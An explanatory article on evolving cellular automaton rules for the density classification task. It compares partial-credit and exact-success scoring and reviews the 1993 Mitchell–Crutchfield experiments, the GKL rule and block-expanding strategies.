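# Partial Credit and Exact Success in Evaluating Evolved Rules

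## What were the rules evolved to do?

An evolutionary search scores many candidate solutions to a problem, keeps the better ones and varies them to make new candidates. When a candidate's output has many parts, the score can give credit for each correct part (partial credit) or only when every part is correct (exact success). Some tasks require every part to be correct, and a search that uses partial credit on them may end with candidates that score well but still fail.

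Researchers drew and measured this distinction in 1993 in work on cellular automata, which are rows of simple cells that all follow one rule. The rules had to determine whether a row held more 1s than 0s.

### Cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update at once at each time step. Every cell uses the same rule, which sets its new state from its current state and those of its neighbours. The automata in this work are one-dimensional and have two states, so each is a row of 0s and 1s. The row closes into a ring, so the last cell's right-hand neighbour is the first cell. The number of cells is the lattice size, N. The starting pattern, or initial configuration, is the input to the computation, and the pattern after some number of steps is the output.

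The rule is a lookup table. It lists every pattern that a cell and its neighbours can form and gives the cell's next state for each. With one neighbour on either side there are three cells to consider, hence 2³ = 8 patterns. Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, use this table as their example:

| Pattern | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
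| Next state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each cell takes whichever state is more common among itself and its two neighbours. One update of a ring of nine cells looks like this:

- before: 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 1
- after: 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0

The first cell is a 0 with a 1 on its right. The cells form a ring, so its left neighbour is the last cell, which is also a 1. Its pattern is 101, so it becomes 1. The fifth cell is a 1 between two 0s, so it becomes 0. A second update changes nothing, because every cell now matches the majority of the group made up of itself and its two neighbours. A configuration that the rule leaves unchanged is called a fixed point.

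The evolved rules had a radius of 3, so a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of the three neighbours on either side. These seven cells can form 2⁷ = 128 patterns, so a rule can be written as a string of 128 bits. The first bit gives the next state for 0000000, the second for 0000001, and so on up to 1111111. Every such string is a rule, so there are 2¹²⁸ rules, roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many to test exhaustively.

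### The density classification task

The density of a configuration is the fraction of its cells in state 1. In the density classification task, a ring of N cells must reach all 1s and stay there if its initial density is above one half, or reach all 0s and stay there if it is below one half. The rule has a limited number of steps to do this, about 2N in several of the experiments. N is always odd, because a ring with an even number of cells could start with a tie, for which the task defines no right answer. Most of the experiments used N = 149, which allows 2¹⁴⁹ initial configurations.

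The rule failed on the nine-cell ring above. The ring started with four 1s and five 0s, so the right output was nine 0s, but the rule stopped at four 1s and five 0s.

An ordinary computer can do the task easily by counting the 1s. Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das point out in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* that a small neural network can do it too, provided that every input feeds into a single output unit. A cellular automaton has no such unit. Each cell responds to only seven cells, while the right answer depends on all 149. Information moves at most three cells per step, so a cell's state cannot affect the far side of the ring, 74 cells away, in fewer than 25 steps. Keeping a running tally of the excess of 1s while scanning a row also requires a counter whose size grows with the logarithm of N. Each cell stores only one bit, so the automaton has to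 hold any tally in the pattern of its cells.

The obvious candidate, local majority voting with the wider neighbourhood, got none right when Crutchfield and colleagues tried it on 10,000 random initial configurations at each of three lattice sizes (149, 599 and 999). Under this rule, each cell takes the most common state among the seven cells in its neighbourhood. Regions rich in 1s quickly become solid blocks of 1s, regions rich in 0s become solid blocks of 0s, and then nothing changes. At the border between two long blocks, the last 1 has three more 1s on its own side and three 0s across the border, so it stays 1 by four votes to three. The first 0 stays 0 for the same reason. The border therefore never moves, even when one state is far more common in the ring as a whole.

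Crutchfield and colleagues checked all 256 rules of radius 1. The best classified about half of the random inputs correctly, which a rule can do by turning every input into all 0s. Their evolved rules of radius 2 reached about 58% at N = 149 but fell back to about half on the longer rings. Radius 3 was the smallest at which they found markedly better behaviour.

The global majority task remains a standard benchmark for computation without central control. Balbi, Perrot and colleagues (2026), in *Non-trivial automata networks do exist that solve the global majority problem*, call it the most fruitful benchmark in their field. No single two-state rule solves it for every input, so the practical aim is to find a rule that comes close, and the search needs a way to measure how close each candidate comes.

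### The GKL rule

The usual standard of comparison is a rule that people designed by hand. The GKL rule takes its name from Gacs, Kurdyumov and Levin. If $s_i(t)$ is the state of cell $i$ at time $t$, then

$$s_i(t+1)=\begin{cases}\text{majority}\,[\,s_i(t),\ s_{i-1}(t),\ s_{i-3}(t)\,] & \text{if } s_i(t)=0,\\[4pt] \text{majority}\,[\,s_i(t),\ s_{i+1}(t),\ s_{i+3}(t)\,] & \text{if } s_i(t)=1.\end{cases}$$

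A cell in state 0 takes the majority state among itself, its left neighbour and the cell three places to its left. A cell in state 1 does the same with the corresponding cells on its right.

This lopsidedness lets the rule get past the frozen borders. In a ring with one long block of 0s and one shorter block of 1s, the border stands still where the 0s lie to the left of the 1s, because the cells beside it read only their own block. Where the 1s lie to the left of the 0s, the cells read the block across the border, and the pattern 111000 turns into 110100 and then into 101010. This alternating patch grows by one cell per step in both directions. It uses up the shorter block first and then meets the longer block at the standing border. The longer block advances over the patch from there at three cells per step, overtakes the patch's other edge and fills the ring, so the rule has compared the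 lengths of two distant blocks using only local votes.

Gach, Kurdyumov and Levin (1978) invented the GKL rule while looking for rows of cells in which any finite patch deviating from a uniform state disappears in finite time, as described in *One-Dimensional Uniform Arrays That Wash Out Finite Islands* (Gach is a transliteration of Gacs). The rule's good but imperfect classification of densities was a by-product. When Mitchell and colleagues ran it on 500 random initial configurations near each of 21 densities between 0 and 1, all of its errors fell close to a density of one half, where it misclassified about 30% of the inputs.

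### The genetic algorithm

Evolving a rule means searching the 2¹²⁸ possible strings with a genetic algorithm, a procedure modelled on natural selection. Mitchell and colleagues used the following version in their 1993 experiment.

1. Generate a population of 100 random strings of 128 bits, each of which is a rule.
2. Run every rule on the same 300 initial configurations and give it the average of its scores.
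3. Rank the rules by score, and copy the top 50, the elite, unchanged into the next generation.
4. Make 50 new rules by crossover. Pick two parents at random from the whole population, cut both strings at the same random place and exchange the pieces. If the cut falls after the fortieth bit, one child has the first parent's first 40 bits and the second parent's last 88, and the other child has the rest.
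5. Mutate each child by flipping bits at random, 3.8 of them on average.
6. Draw 300 fresh initial configurations and go back to step 2. A run lasts 100 generations.

The fresh inputs matter because 300 tests give only a rough estimate of a rule's quality, and a mediocre rule can do well on one set by luck. A rule that stays in the elite for ten generations has done well on 3,000 inputs.

The only thing about a rule that affects its survival is its score, usually called its fitness. The procedure does not check whether the lookup table has a sensible design or how a ring reached its final configuration. Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das (1996) write in *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms* that the algorithm has to find individuals with high fitness but "is not told what traits the individuals should have".

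In the 1993 set-up, Mitchell and colleagues gave exactly half of the test inputs a majority of 1s, because even a slight imbalance can favor rules that don't classify anything. If 51% of the inputs had more 1s than 0s, a rule that turns practically everything into 1s would score about 0.51, and one that turns practically everything into 0s would score about 0.49. All the rules in the first generation score close to 0.5, so this small difference can decide which of them enter the elite, and they warn that the resulting bias can persist well into later generations.

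### Two scores for one output

Step 2 does not specify how to score a single final configuration. Suppose a ring of 149 cells starts with more 1s than 0s, so the correct output is all 1s, but the rule finishes with 134 cells in state 1 and 15 in state 0. Partial credit gives the rule about 0.9 for this input because about 90% of the cells are correct, while exact success gives it 0 because some cells are wrong.

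The two scores agree when every cell in the ring ends up right (both 1) or every cell ends up wrong (both 0). They differ in all other cases. For example, a ring with one wrong cell gets 0.99 for partial credit and 0 for exact success. A rule's partial-credit fitness and exact performance are the averages of these scores over many initial configurations.

Exact success is the score that matches the task. If all the cells agree, any one of them gives the answer. A ring with 134 1s and 15 0s still has to be counted, which is the job the rule was supposed to do. Partial credit is useful for a search, though, because it separates a rule that leaves 15 cells wrong from one that leaves 70 wrong, while exact success scores both zero.

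The physicist Norman Packard used partial credit in the 1988 experiment that set density classification as a task for a genetic algorithm. According to Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber, in *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, the GKL rule gave him the idea for the task. Packard wanted a demanding computation to test whether evolution favours rules near the transition between orderly and chaotic behaviour. He ran each rule on initial configurations whose densities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and defined its fitness as the average fraction of cells that ended in the correct state.

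Packard's one adjustment was to average the fraction of correct cells over the last few steps instead of taking it from the last step alone. Some early rules flipped the entire ring between all 0s and all 1s at every step, and they often happened to be in the correct phase when the run stopped, though they would have been wrong one step later. Averaging pulls the score of a flipping rule back towards one half, while a ring that settles down with 90% of its cells correct still scores 0.9.

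## How can a rule score well on partial credit and still fail the task?

Both scores come from a single measurement. Run a rule on one input and let $X$ be the fraction of cells that end in the correct state. Partial-credit fitness, $F$, and exact performance, $P$, are then

$$F = \text{mean of } X, \qquad P = \Pr(X = 1).$$

The task also requires the ring to stay in its final state, so a run should count towards $P$ only if it ends at a fixed point. The flipping rules in Packard's experiment failed this requirement. To meet it, a rule must send 0000000 to 0 and 1111111 to 1, which fixes two bits of its lookup table.

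### The size of the gap

Divide the inputs into those that the rule gets completely right and those that it doesn't. The first group is a fraction $P$ of the total, and every input in it has $X = 1$. Write $m$ for the average of $X$ over the failures. Then

$$F = P \times 1 + (1-P) \times m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F - P = (1-P)\,m.$$

The gap between partial-credit fitness $F$ and exact performance $P$ is the failure rate multiplied by the average fraction of cells that are correct when the rule fails. Suppose a rule fails on 40% of inputs and leaves a tenth of the cells wrong each time. Its exact performance is 0.60, but its partial-credit fitness is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.96. Another rule may fail just as often but turn every cell in the ring to the wrong state when it does. Its failures receive no partial credit, so it scores 0.60 on both measures. If a rule never succeeds, $P$ is 0 and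 the gap equals $F$.

Some of the rules that Mitchell and colleagues evolved in 1993 had failures of the first kind. One rule started from a ring with a density of about 0.40, so the right output was all 0s and about 60% of the cells were already correct. After 148 steps the rule had lowered the density to about 0.17, which gives $X = 0.83$ but no valid answer. Another rule took a ring from a density of about 0.56 to about 0.75 when the right output was all 1s, for an $X$ of 0.75. The two rules had fitnesses of about 0.80 and 0.87, and Mitchell and colleagues remark that rules at this stage often "rely on partial credit".

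### How much exact success a high score guarantees

A failed ring has at least one wrong cell, so $X$ is at most $1 - 1/N$ on every failure, and so is the average $m$. Putting this into the formula for $F$ gives

$$F \le P + (1-P)\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right) = 1 - \frac{1-P}{N}, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad P \ge 1 - N(1-F).$$

The quantity $N(1-F)$ is the average number of wrong cells per run. Every failed run has at least one wrong cell, so the share of runs that fail cannot exceed this average.

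$F$ guarantees that a rule gets some inputs exactly right only when the average is below one wrong cell per run, which requires $F$ above $1 - 1/N$. That threshold is 0.9933 for 149 cells, 0.9983 for 599 and 0.999 for 999. Below it, a rule could in principle fail every time. To guarantee that a rule gets nine inputs in ten exactly right at $N = 149$, $F$ must reach about 0.9993, or an average of one wrong cell in every ten runs.

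This is a worst case, and a rule can do much better than its partial-credit score guarantees. Mitchell and colleagues measured a partial-credit fitness of about 0.98 for the GKL rule, an average of three wrong cells per run. A rule with that score could still fail every run, but the GKL rule's exact performance was also about 0.98.

The same inequality appears in research on multi-label classification, where a program gives one item several labels, such as the topics of a news story. Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues prove in *Regret Analysis for Performance Metrics in Multi-Label Classification* that the share of items with any wrong label is at least the error rate per label and at most that rate times the number of labels. These bounds are close together for three labels, but so far apart for 149 cells that the upper one is usually useless.

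When there are few labels, methods that train on the per-label score often do as well on exact success as methods that train on exact success directly, and sometimes better. Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Multi-label classification*, use the inequality to explain this. When the multiplier is small, a low error rate per label forces a low rate of exact failure. They also derive bounds on how well the trained program will do on new data. For exact success, the bound loosens in proportion to the number of labels if the program trained on the per-label score, but only with the square root of that number if it trained on exact success. The inequality also holds for a genetic algorithm, because it is only arithmetic, but the bounds apply to kernel methods, a family of statistical learners, and there is no reason to expect the square root to carry over.

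### Scattered errors and shared errors

An $F$ of 0.99 at $N = 149$ means an average of about 1.5 wrong cells per run. $P$ can then be anything from 0 to 0.99, depending on how the wrong cells are distributed across runs. If about half the runs end with one wrong cell and the others with two, no run succeeds. If all the errors fall in 1% of runs, where every cell is wrong, the other 99% succeed.

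Between these extremes is a rule whose cells err independently of one another. If each cell is right with probability $F$, all $N$ are right with probability $F^N$. This falls quickly as the ring grows:

| Pattern of errors, with $F = 0.99$ | $P$ at $N = 149$ | $P$ at $N = 599$ | $P$ at $N = 999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few wrong cells in every run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent errors | 0.22 | 0.0024 | 0.00004 |
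| Every ring wholly right or wholly wrong | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

*On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification* (Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues, 2012) gives the smallest possible example, a program that predicts two labels and gets each one right 90% of the time. It gets both right 81% of the time if the errors are independent, but 90% of the time if they always occur together. The score per label is 0.90 in both cases, so measuring it more carefully would not reveal the difference.

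Adjacent cells in a real automaton share six of their seven inputs, so their errors are not independent and wrong cells tend to come in blocks. For a given $F$, there are usually fewer failed runs than the independent model predicts, with more wrong cells in each. The model is therefore a reference point and a poor way to estimate $P$ from $F$. The only safe way to find $P$ is to count the runs that end with every cell right.

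At the far end, some rules always finish at all 0s or all 1s. Every run then has $X = 1$ or $X = 0$, so $F$ and $P$ are equal at every lattice size. Crutchfield and colleagues evolved some rules that come very close to this by sending almost every ring to the same state whatever the input. For one that defaults to 0s, they measured an exact performance of 0.500 at all three lattice sizes, and its partial-credit fitness on the same inputs must be about 0.5 too. The two scores can therefore agree even when a rule does no better than chance.

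### Rules that do little or nothing

The simplest rule leaves every cell as it is. It does no computation but gets substantial partial credit, because the task defines the correct state as the one most cells are already in. The values of $F$ below for this rule and for local majority voting come from direct calculation, not a published experiment.

If a fraction $\rho$ of the cells start as 1s, a rule that changes nothing scores $X = \max(\rho, 1-\rho)$. On density-uniform inputs, where every density is equally likely, $X$ is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 and averages 0.75. On unbiased inputs, where a fair coin sets each cell, the number of 1s in a ring of 149 cells differs from half by about 4.9 on average, so about 79 cells are already correct and $F$ is about 0.53. The rule achieves exact success only when the ring starts as all 0s or all 1s. This happens about once in 75 density-uniform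 inputs, if each possible number of 1s is equally likely, and almost never on unbiased inputs.

One step of local majority voting raises the score further. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the ring is in the majority state. A cell becomes correct if at least four of the seven cells it reads are in that state. If those seven are treated as independent draws, the probability is

$$g(q) = \sum_{k=4}^{7} \binom{7}{k} q^k (1-q)^{7-k}.$$

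When $q$ is 0.60, $g$ is 0.71, and when $q$ is 0.75, $g$ is 0.93. Voting enlarges any existing majority, so a single step turns a modest lead into a high score. Averaging $g$ over density-uniform inputs gives an $F$ of about 0.86. On unbiased inputs, the lead is so small that $F$ is only about 0.57.

Yet local majority never succeeded when Crutchfield and colleagues tested it on unbiased inputs. The table compares it with the do-nothing rule and a rule that always ends at all 0s. For local majority, the values of $F$ are from after one step, and $P$ is the published figure for complete runs.

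| Rule, at $N = 149$ | $F$, density-uniform | $F$, unbiased | $P$, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ends at all 0s | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Changes nothing | 0.75 | 0.53 | practically 0 |
| Local majority | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.000 |

Partial credit and exact success on unbiased inputs rank the three rules differently, with exact success putting the constant rule first. The constant rule ignores its input, so it is no better at the task in any useful sense. Exact success also has a trivial baseline of 0.50, which a rule has to beat before its score means much.

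Local majority voting succeeds on very lopsided inputs. If a ring has three or fewer cells in the minority state, no cell's neighborhood contains four of them, and the whole ring becomes correct in one step. It fails on unbiased inputs because blocks of equal cells freeze. *The Structure of Configurations in One-Dimensional Majority Cellular Automata* (Nakar and Ron, 2022) shows that under majority voting with radius $r$, a run of $r+1$ equal cells can never change, whatever surrounds it. For radius 3, a run of four cells is enough, because each cell's seven-cell neighborhood includes all four.

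A ring that contains both four 1s in a row and four 0s in a row can therefore never become uniform. Counting the possible rings shows that more than 99% of unbiased inputs at $N = 149$ initially contain both, so the rule is certain to fail on them.

Nakar and Ron prove that under this rule every ring ends either in runs of at least $r+1$ cells (possibly one run that fills the ring) or in a short pattern that repeats all the way round, such as 0011. For radius 3 they list all the repeating patterns, and every one has an even length, so none fits a ring with an odd number of cells. All three lattice sizes are odd, so the rule must end in frozen blocks unless it reaches a uniform ring. In simulations that they cite, rings of 1,000 cells tended to settle in fewer than five steps.

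A more recent benchmark, *CellARC* (Lžičař, 2025), has the same problem with trivial answers. It tests whether a learning system can work out the rule of an unknown cellular automaton with up to six colours. Each puzzle gives five examples of an input row and the row the hidden rule produces from it, and the system must predict the output for a sixth input row. The main score is the fraction of cells the system gets right. On test puzzles similar to the training puzzles, the best model that Lžičař trained scored 58.0%. Filling the whole row with the most common colour in the puzzle scored 50.4%, and copying the input scored 32.7%. A reader who saw only the 58.0% could easily think the model had worked out more than half of the rules. Lžičař treats the most-common-colour answer as a check that any model has to pass before its score counts as evidence that it found the rule.

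### When the scores rank rules differently

A genetic algorithm that copies its top 50 rules into the next generation uses only their order. A large gap does no harm to such a search if it leaves the order alone. The formula for $F$ shows when that happens. Rewrite it as

$$F = m + (1-m)\,P.$$

If $m$ is the same for every rule in the population, then $F$ rises whenever $P$ rises, and the two scores produce the same ranking. They can rank rules differently only when some rules get more cells right than others on the inputs they fail. Suppose rule A gets 60% of inputs exactly right and half of the cells right on the rest, while rule B gets 40% of inputs exactly right and 80% of the cells right on the rest. Rule A scores 0.80 on partial credit and rule B scores 0.88, so the search favors rule B even though it succeeds less often.

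This matters more later in the search. In the first generation, almost no rule does better than chance on exact success, and differences in $m$ may be the only guide. Later, when several rules succeed often, differences in $m$ can hide which rule succeeds most often.

*Regret Analysis*, by Dembczyński and colleagues, shows that the best possible predictor is the same under both scores if each input has one certain right answer. Density classification has that property, so a perfect rule would rank first on either score. But the proof allows any predictor, and Wu and Zhu object that a real learning method can choose only from a restricted set. Their objection applies fully here because no two-state rule is perfect on all lattice sizes. The search is choosing among imperfect rules, and the theorem does not guarantee that both scores will rank the same one first.

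When the right answer is uncertain, the rule with the best partial score may not be the one most often exactly right. In a two-item version of the construction in *Regret Analysis*, the right answer is 10 on 48% of occasions, 01 on another 48% and 11 on the remaining 4%. Always answering 11 gets each item right 52% of the time, which is the best possible partial score, but gets both right only 4% of the time. Always answering 10 has a partial score of 50% and gets both right 48% of the time. Answering 11 instead of 10 therefore raises the partial score by two points and lowers exact success by 44. Dembczyński and colleagues prove that the loss in exact success from choosing the best partial-credit predictor is always less than 50 percentage points but can come arbitrarily close to 50.

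### What to record

An experimenter who already computes partial credit has $X$ for every run and should keep those values instead of storing only their average. $F$, $P$ and $m$ can all be calculated from them with almost no extra computation. Both scores then describe the same rule on the same inputs, so a difference between them cannot come from one set of inputs being easier.

Reporting only exact successes also loses information, because it hides near misses. In *Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI*, Xu and Miikkulainen (2025) trained automata whose update rule is a small neural network, using a separate automaton for each of 172 grid puzzles from the ARC collection. In each puzzle, a solver sees a few examples of a transformation and must apply it to a new grid. The automata solved 23 puzzles perfectly (13.37%) and got more than 90% of the final grid right on another 48. There were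 about twice as many near misses as successes, and Xu and Miikkulainen point out that the pass rate alone gives little idea of how many puzzles were nearly solved.

A histogram of $X$ shows this for every level of success at once. Peaks at 0 and 1 with nothing in between mean that the rule always brings all cells to the same answer, right or wrong, so $F$ can stand in for $P$. A peak just below 1 means that the rule leaves a few cells wrong, which a small change to the lookup table might fix. If the values cluster around 0.53 on unbiased inputs, the rule may have done little more than preserve the initial majority.

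Similar values in the middle of the histogram can have opposite causes. Mitchell and colleagues show one rule that was spreading a block of 1s across a ring that should have gone to all 1s, but so slowly that many cells were still wrong at the cut-off. It reached the correct state only at step 480. Another rule created a block of 1s in a ring that should have gone to all 0s, then spread it until the whole ring was wrong at step 180. Both rings would have earned partial credit partway through, but with more time the first would have earned full credit and the second none. It therefore helps to run a sample of the intermediate cases for longer and record $X$ again.

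The last thing to record is whether $F$ and $P$ rank the candidate rules alike. A correlation between the two rankings can measure this, but it gives equal weight to bad rules that the search would discard anyway. For a search that keeps an elite of 50, a more direct check is to count, in each generation, how many of the top 50 rules by $F$ are also in the top 50 by $P$. If 48 match, switching to the exact score would barely have changed which rules the search kept in that generation. If only 20 match, selecting by partial credit produces a different set of parents, which a low average gap would not have revealed.

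## What did the 1993 experiment find when it used both scores?

Mitchell and colleagues ran a simpler version of this comparison in 1993. They evolved rules using partial credit, then measured the exact success of the last generation's elite rules on new inputs. The best rules scored about 0.95 on both measures, but the average elite rule scored much lower on exact success than on partial credit.

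### The claim under test

The experiment tested Packard's conclusion from his 1988 runs that a demanding task makes evolution favour rules at the "edge of chaos", near the transition from order to chaos. He measured each rule by λ, the fraction of 1s among the 128 output bits of its table. The transition lay near λ values of 0.23 and 0.83, and his evolved rules clustered around both.

Mitchell and colleagues had reason to expect a different result, because density classification treats 0s and 1s alike, so a good rule should have about equal numbers of each in its table. A rule with a low λ tends to remove 1s. On some rings that start with a small majority of 1s, it will push the density below one half, and from there even an otherwise sound rule will finish at all 0s. The GKL rule has a λ of exactly one half.

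Their results fit this argument. They found no rules in the two regions where Packard's had clustered, and most of their final rules had a λ near 0.43 or 0.57. These values are close to 0.5 partly because most 128-bit strings contain roughly equal numbers of 0s and 1s. When they switched selection off and chose the elite at random, the population still drifted to λ = 0.5, but it did not split into two groups on either side, so selection must cause the split. They never established why Packard's results differed. In the published version of the paper, Mitchell and colleagues suspect extra sources of randomness in his algorithm, such as a higher mutation rate and regular injections of new random rules.

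### The set-up and the step limit

The 1993 experiment consisted of 30 runs of the genetic algorithm described earlier, each from a different random seed, on rings of 149 cells with density-uniform inputs. The starting rules were random but spread evenly over λ, so every run began with some rules that turned nearly everything into 0s and some that turned nearly everything into 1s.

A single rule's partial-credit fitness varied across sets of 300 inputs with a standard deviation of about 0.015, so a rule measured at 0.95 may be no better than one measured at 0.93.

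The program drew each rule's step limit from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 320, the most steps the GKL rule had taken to settle in the paper's trials at this lattice size. The standard deviation was the square root of the mean, about 18, so nearly all the limits fell between 265 and 375.

The limit varied because a fixed one had let useless rules score well. In early tests with a fixed limit and a small, unchanging set of inputs, Mitchell and colleagues found the same flipping rules that Packard had. Such a rule sends 0000000 to 1 and 1111111 to 0, so a uniform ring flips at every step, and its state at the cut-off depends only on when it became uniform and in which state. With few inputs and a known cut-off, the search could find a rule whose timing happened to leave the ring in the right state at the last step for each input. These rules did very badly on a different set of inputs.

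Packard had dealt with these rules by averaging the score over the last few steps. The random limit instead makes their high scores unlikely to last. Suppose a flipping rule makes every ring uniform and scores 0.9 when the limit is even and 0.1 when it is odd, with both equally likely. The rule can still score 0.9 in one generation by chance, but doing so in ten generations in a row would require ten even limits, a chance of about one in 1,000. Mitchell and colleagues add that varying the limit may not have been necessary, since they had seen the problem in tests with smaller, fixed sets of inputs.

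### Four stages of evolution

Nearly every run went through the same four stages, which Mitchell and colleagues call epochs. They identified each stage by what its best rules did, and each brought a jump in the best fitness.

| Stage | Usual timing | Partial-credit fitness | What the best rules do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generation 0 | About 0.5 | Favour one state regardless of the input |
| 2 | Generations 1 to 10 | 0.6 to 0.7 | Send mostly-0 patterns to 0 and mostly-1 patterns to 1 |
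| 3 | By generation 20 | 0.75 to 0.85 at first | Expand large blocks of one state |
| 4 | By generation 40 | 0.90 to 0.95 | Expand blocks of a better-tuned size |

At the start, very different rules had almost the same $F$. A random rule that leaves a ring disordered gets about half of the cells right on any input, so its $F$ is about 0.5 and its $P$ is almost zero. A rule that sends everything to 0 also has an $F$ of 0.5, but its $P$ is 0.5. Rules with a very high or very low λ had a slightly higher $F$ because they classified nearly all the inputs on one side correctly and got a few cells right on the other.

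The first real improvement was a table whose outputs followed the local majority. The table's first 64 entries are the patterns that begin with 0, and 42 have more 0s than 1s. The last 64 begin with 1, and 42 have more 1s than 0s. A rule with mostly 0s in the first half and mostly 1s in the second half is therefore a crude majority vote. Crossover can build such a rule by joining the front of one parent to the back of another, and Mitchell and colleagues presume this is why the step came so early.

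These rules did respond to the input, but their fitness was still below the 0.75 that a rule gets on density-uniform inputs by leaving every cell unchanged. With no such rule for comparison, the search kept them because they scored higher than the other 90 or so rules in the population.

The next jump came with block expansion, a strategy that could classify many inputs completely. Fitness then rose as the search refined the strategy, before levelling off. Mitchell and colleagues extended 16 of the runs to 300 generations and saw no appreciable gain. No evolved rule scored above 0.95, compared with 0.98 for the GKL rule.

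The genetic algorithm's scores plateaued, but they were still much higher than those of a simpler search, steepest-ascent hill climbing, given the same number of fitness evaluations. Steepest-ascent hill climbing repeatedly makes the best available small change to a single rule.

### How block expansion works

A block-expanding rule turns the whole ring to its default state, either 0 or 1, unless it meets a long enough block of the other state, which it spreads until it fills the ring. *Evolving Cellular Automata to Perform Computations* (Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das, 1997) describes a rule from later runs, trained on exact success, that expands blocks of seven or more adjacent or almost adjacent 1s.

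The strategy works because long blocks of 1s are rare in rings with few 1s and common in rings with many. The table gives the chance that a ring of 149 cells contains at least one run of seven 1s, calculated directly by treating each cell as an independent draw.

| Density of 1s | Chance of a run of seven or more 1s |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.6 | 84% |
| 0.7 | 99% |

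An idealised rule would always end at all 1s if the ring contained a run of seven 1s and at all 0s if it didn't. By the same calculation, averaged over density-uniform inputs, this rule would classify about 92% of them correctly. The figure drops to about 86% with a threshold of either five or ten. Runs of five 1s turn up too often in rings that should go to all 0s, while many rings with a modest majority of 1s contain no run of ten. Seven is the best whole-number threshold for this lattice size and mix of inputs.

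The idealised rule comes close to the best evolved rules, which scored about 0.93 to 0.95. A search can therefore reach most of that score by finding the block strategy and tuning one length. The rule detects a block locally and spreads it, unlike the GKL rule, which compares one part of the ring with another. Mitchell and colleagues therefore say that block expansion involves no global coordination, and the rules that use it do worse on larger lattices.

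The choice of default state explains the two groups on either side of λ = 0.5. A rule that expands blocks of 1s must not create such a block by accident, because it would spread the block over a ring that should have gone to 0. A table with more 0s than 1s makes this error less likely by clearing stray 1s quickly. A rule that expands blocks of 0s needs more 1s for the same reason.

Each run settled on one version, usually the first it found. Fourteen runs ended with a low λ and sixteen with a high one. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this early commitment blocked later progress. The GKL rule expands 1s and 0s in the same way, which requires many carefully balanced entries in the table. A population that has already specialised in one state would have difficulty finding that balance.

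### What wrong answers earned

Early block-expanding rules often failed to finish clearing the ring. Mitchell and colleagues show one such rule on two inputs. It took a ring with a density of 0.54 to all 1s, which earns 1 on either score. It took the other, the ring from the previous section, from 0.40 to only 0.17, which earns 0.83 in partial credit and 0 for exact success. Averaged over the two inputs, the rule's $F$ is about 0.92 and its $P$ is 0.50.

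The second example is the reverse of the first, a rule that defaults to 1s. It classified a ring with a density of 0.42 correctly, but raised the density of the other ring from the previous section only from 0.56 to 0.75. Its $F$ on the two inputs is therefore about 0.88, and its $P$ is again 0.50.

A rule that changed nothing would have scored 0.60 and 0.56 on the two failed rings. The evolved rules scored about 0.2 higher because they moved each ring towards the right answer, though they didn't reach it. These figures describe the rings at step 148, where the published diagrams end. The rules had about 320 steps in the actual runs, so their credit would have been different if the rings were still changing after step 148.

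Mitchell and colleagues also illustrate three common errors by early block-expanding rules. The table compares what each one earns at the real step limit.

| Error | Initial density | Partial credit | Exact success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expands a block of 1s that is too small | 0.39 | The share of cells still at 0, or nothing once the 1s fill the ring | 0 |
| Expands a block of 1s too slowly | 0.59 | The share of cells already at 1 | 0 |
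| Creates a block of 1s and expands it | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The slow rule needed 480 steps, far more than any likely limit, so its unfinished answer earned points only under partial credit. The rule that created a block had made every cell wrong by step 180, well before the cut-off, and the two scores agreed. For the block that was too small, the two scores differ only if the 1s had not finished spreading by the cut-off.

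Under partial credit, a rule's score therefore depends on how fast its mistakes spread. If a ring should go to all 0s but a wrong block of ten 1s grows by 0.3 cells per step, the block covers 106 cells after 320 steps, and the rule scores 0.29 for the other 43. If the block grew by one cell per step, it would fill the ring and the rule would score 0. When the block is the right one to expand, the same slow growth lowers the score from 1 to 0.71. Faster growth still raises the average score, as long as the rule expands right blocks more often than wrong ones. Under exact success, the rule scores 0 in both slow cases.

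### The retest

Mitchell and colleagues then tested the 1,500 elite rules from the final generations of all 30 runs for exact performance. Each rule ran on 300 new density-uniform inputs for 1,000 steps. They grouped the rules by λ and compared the results with the partial-credit scores from the end of evolution.

In every group, the mean exact performance was much lower than the mean fitness. The best exact performance in each group was about the same as the best fitness, and the highest overall was about 0.95. Mitchell and colleagues give the means only as points on a graph, so the size of the average gap is uncertain, but they describe it as large.

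In some groups, the best exact performance was slightly higher than the best fitness. This would be impossible if both scores came from the same runs, because a rule's $P$ can never exceed its $F$. The paper attributes the difference to using different inputs for the two measurements. The longer runs may also have contributed.

The retest raised the step limit as well as changing the score, which makes the low means more striking. A ring that reaches the correct fixed point stays there, so extra steps can only add exact successes. The slow rule in the table above would have failed at step 320 but passed at step 1,000. Apart from sampling noise, the average gap at the original limit must have been at least as large as the one they found.

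### Why the best rules agreed and the average rules did not

The explanation below is an inference from the gap formula, $F - P = (1-P)\,m$, where $m$ is the average fraction of correct cells on failed inputs. Mitchell and colleagues did not publish $m$ or the distribution of final states.

An $F$ of 0.95 is too low to guarantee any exact successes at $N = 149$, but the best rules had many, which suggests that their errors were concentrated in a small share of the runs. Block expansion would produce this pattern. A well-tuned block-expanding rule turns almost every ring into all 0s or all 1s, so when it fails, most or all of the cells are wrong and $m$ is near zero.

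The agreement at the top is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a rule with a $P$ of 0.95 cannot have a gap above 0.05, however its failed runs turn out. A gap of 0.02 would be hard to see with scores this noisy, yet it would mean that 40% of the cells were correct in an average failure. The figures are therefore consistent with either a zero or a moderate $m$.

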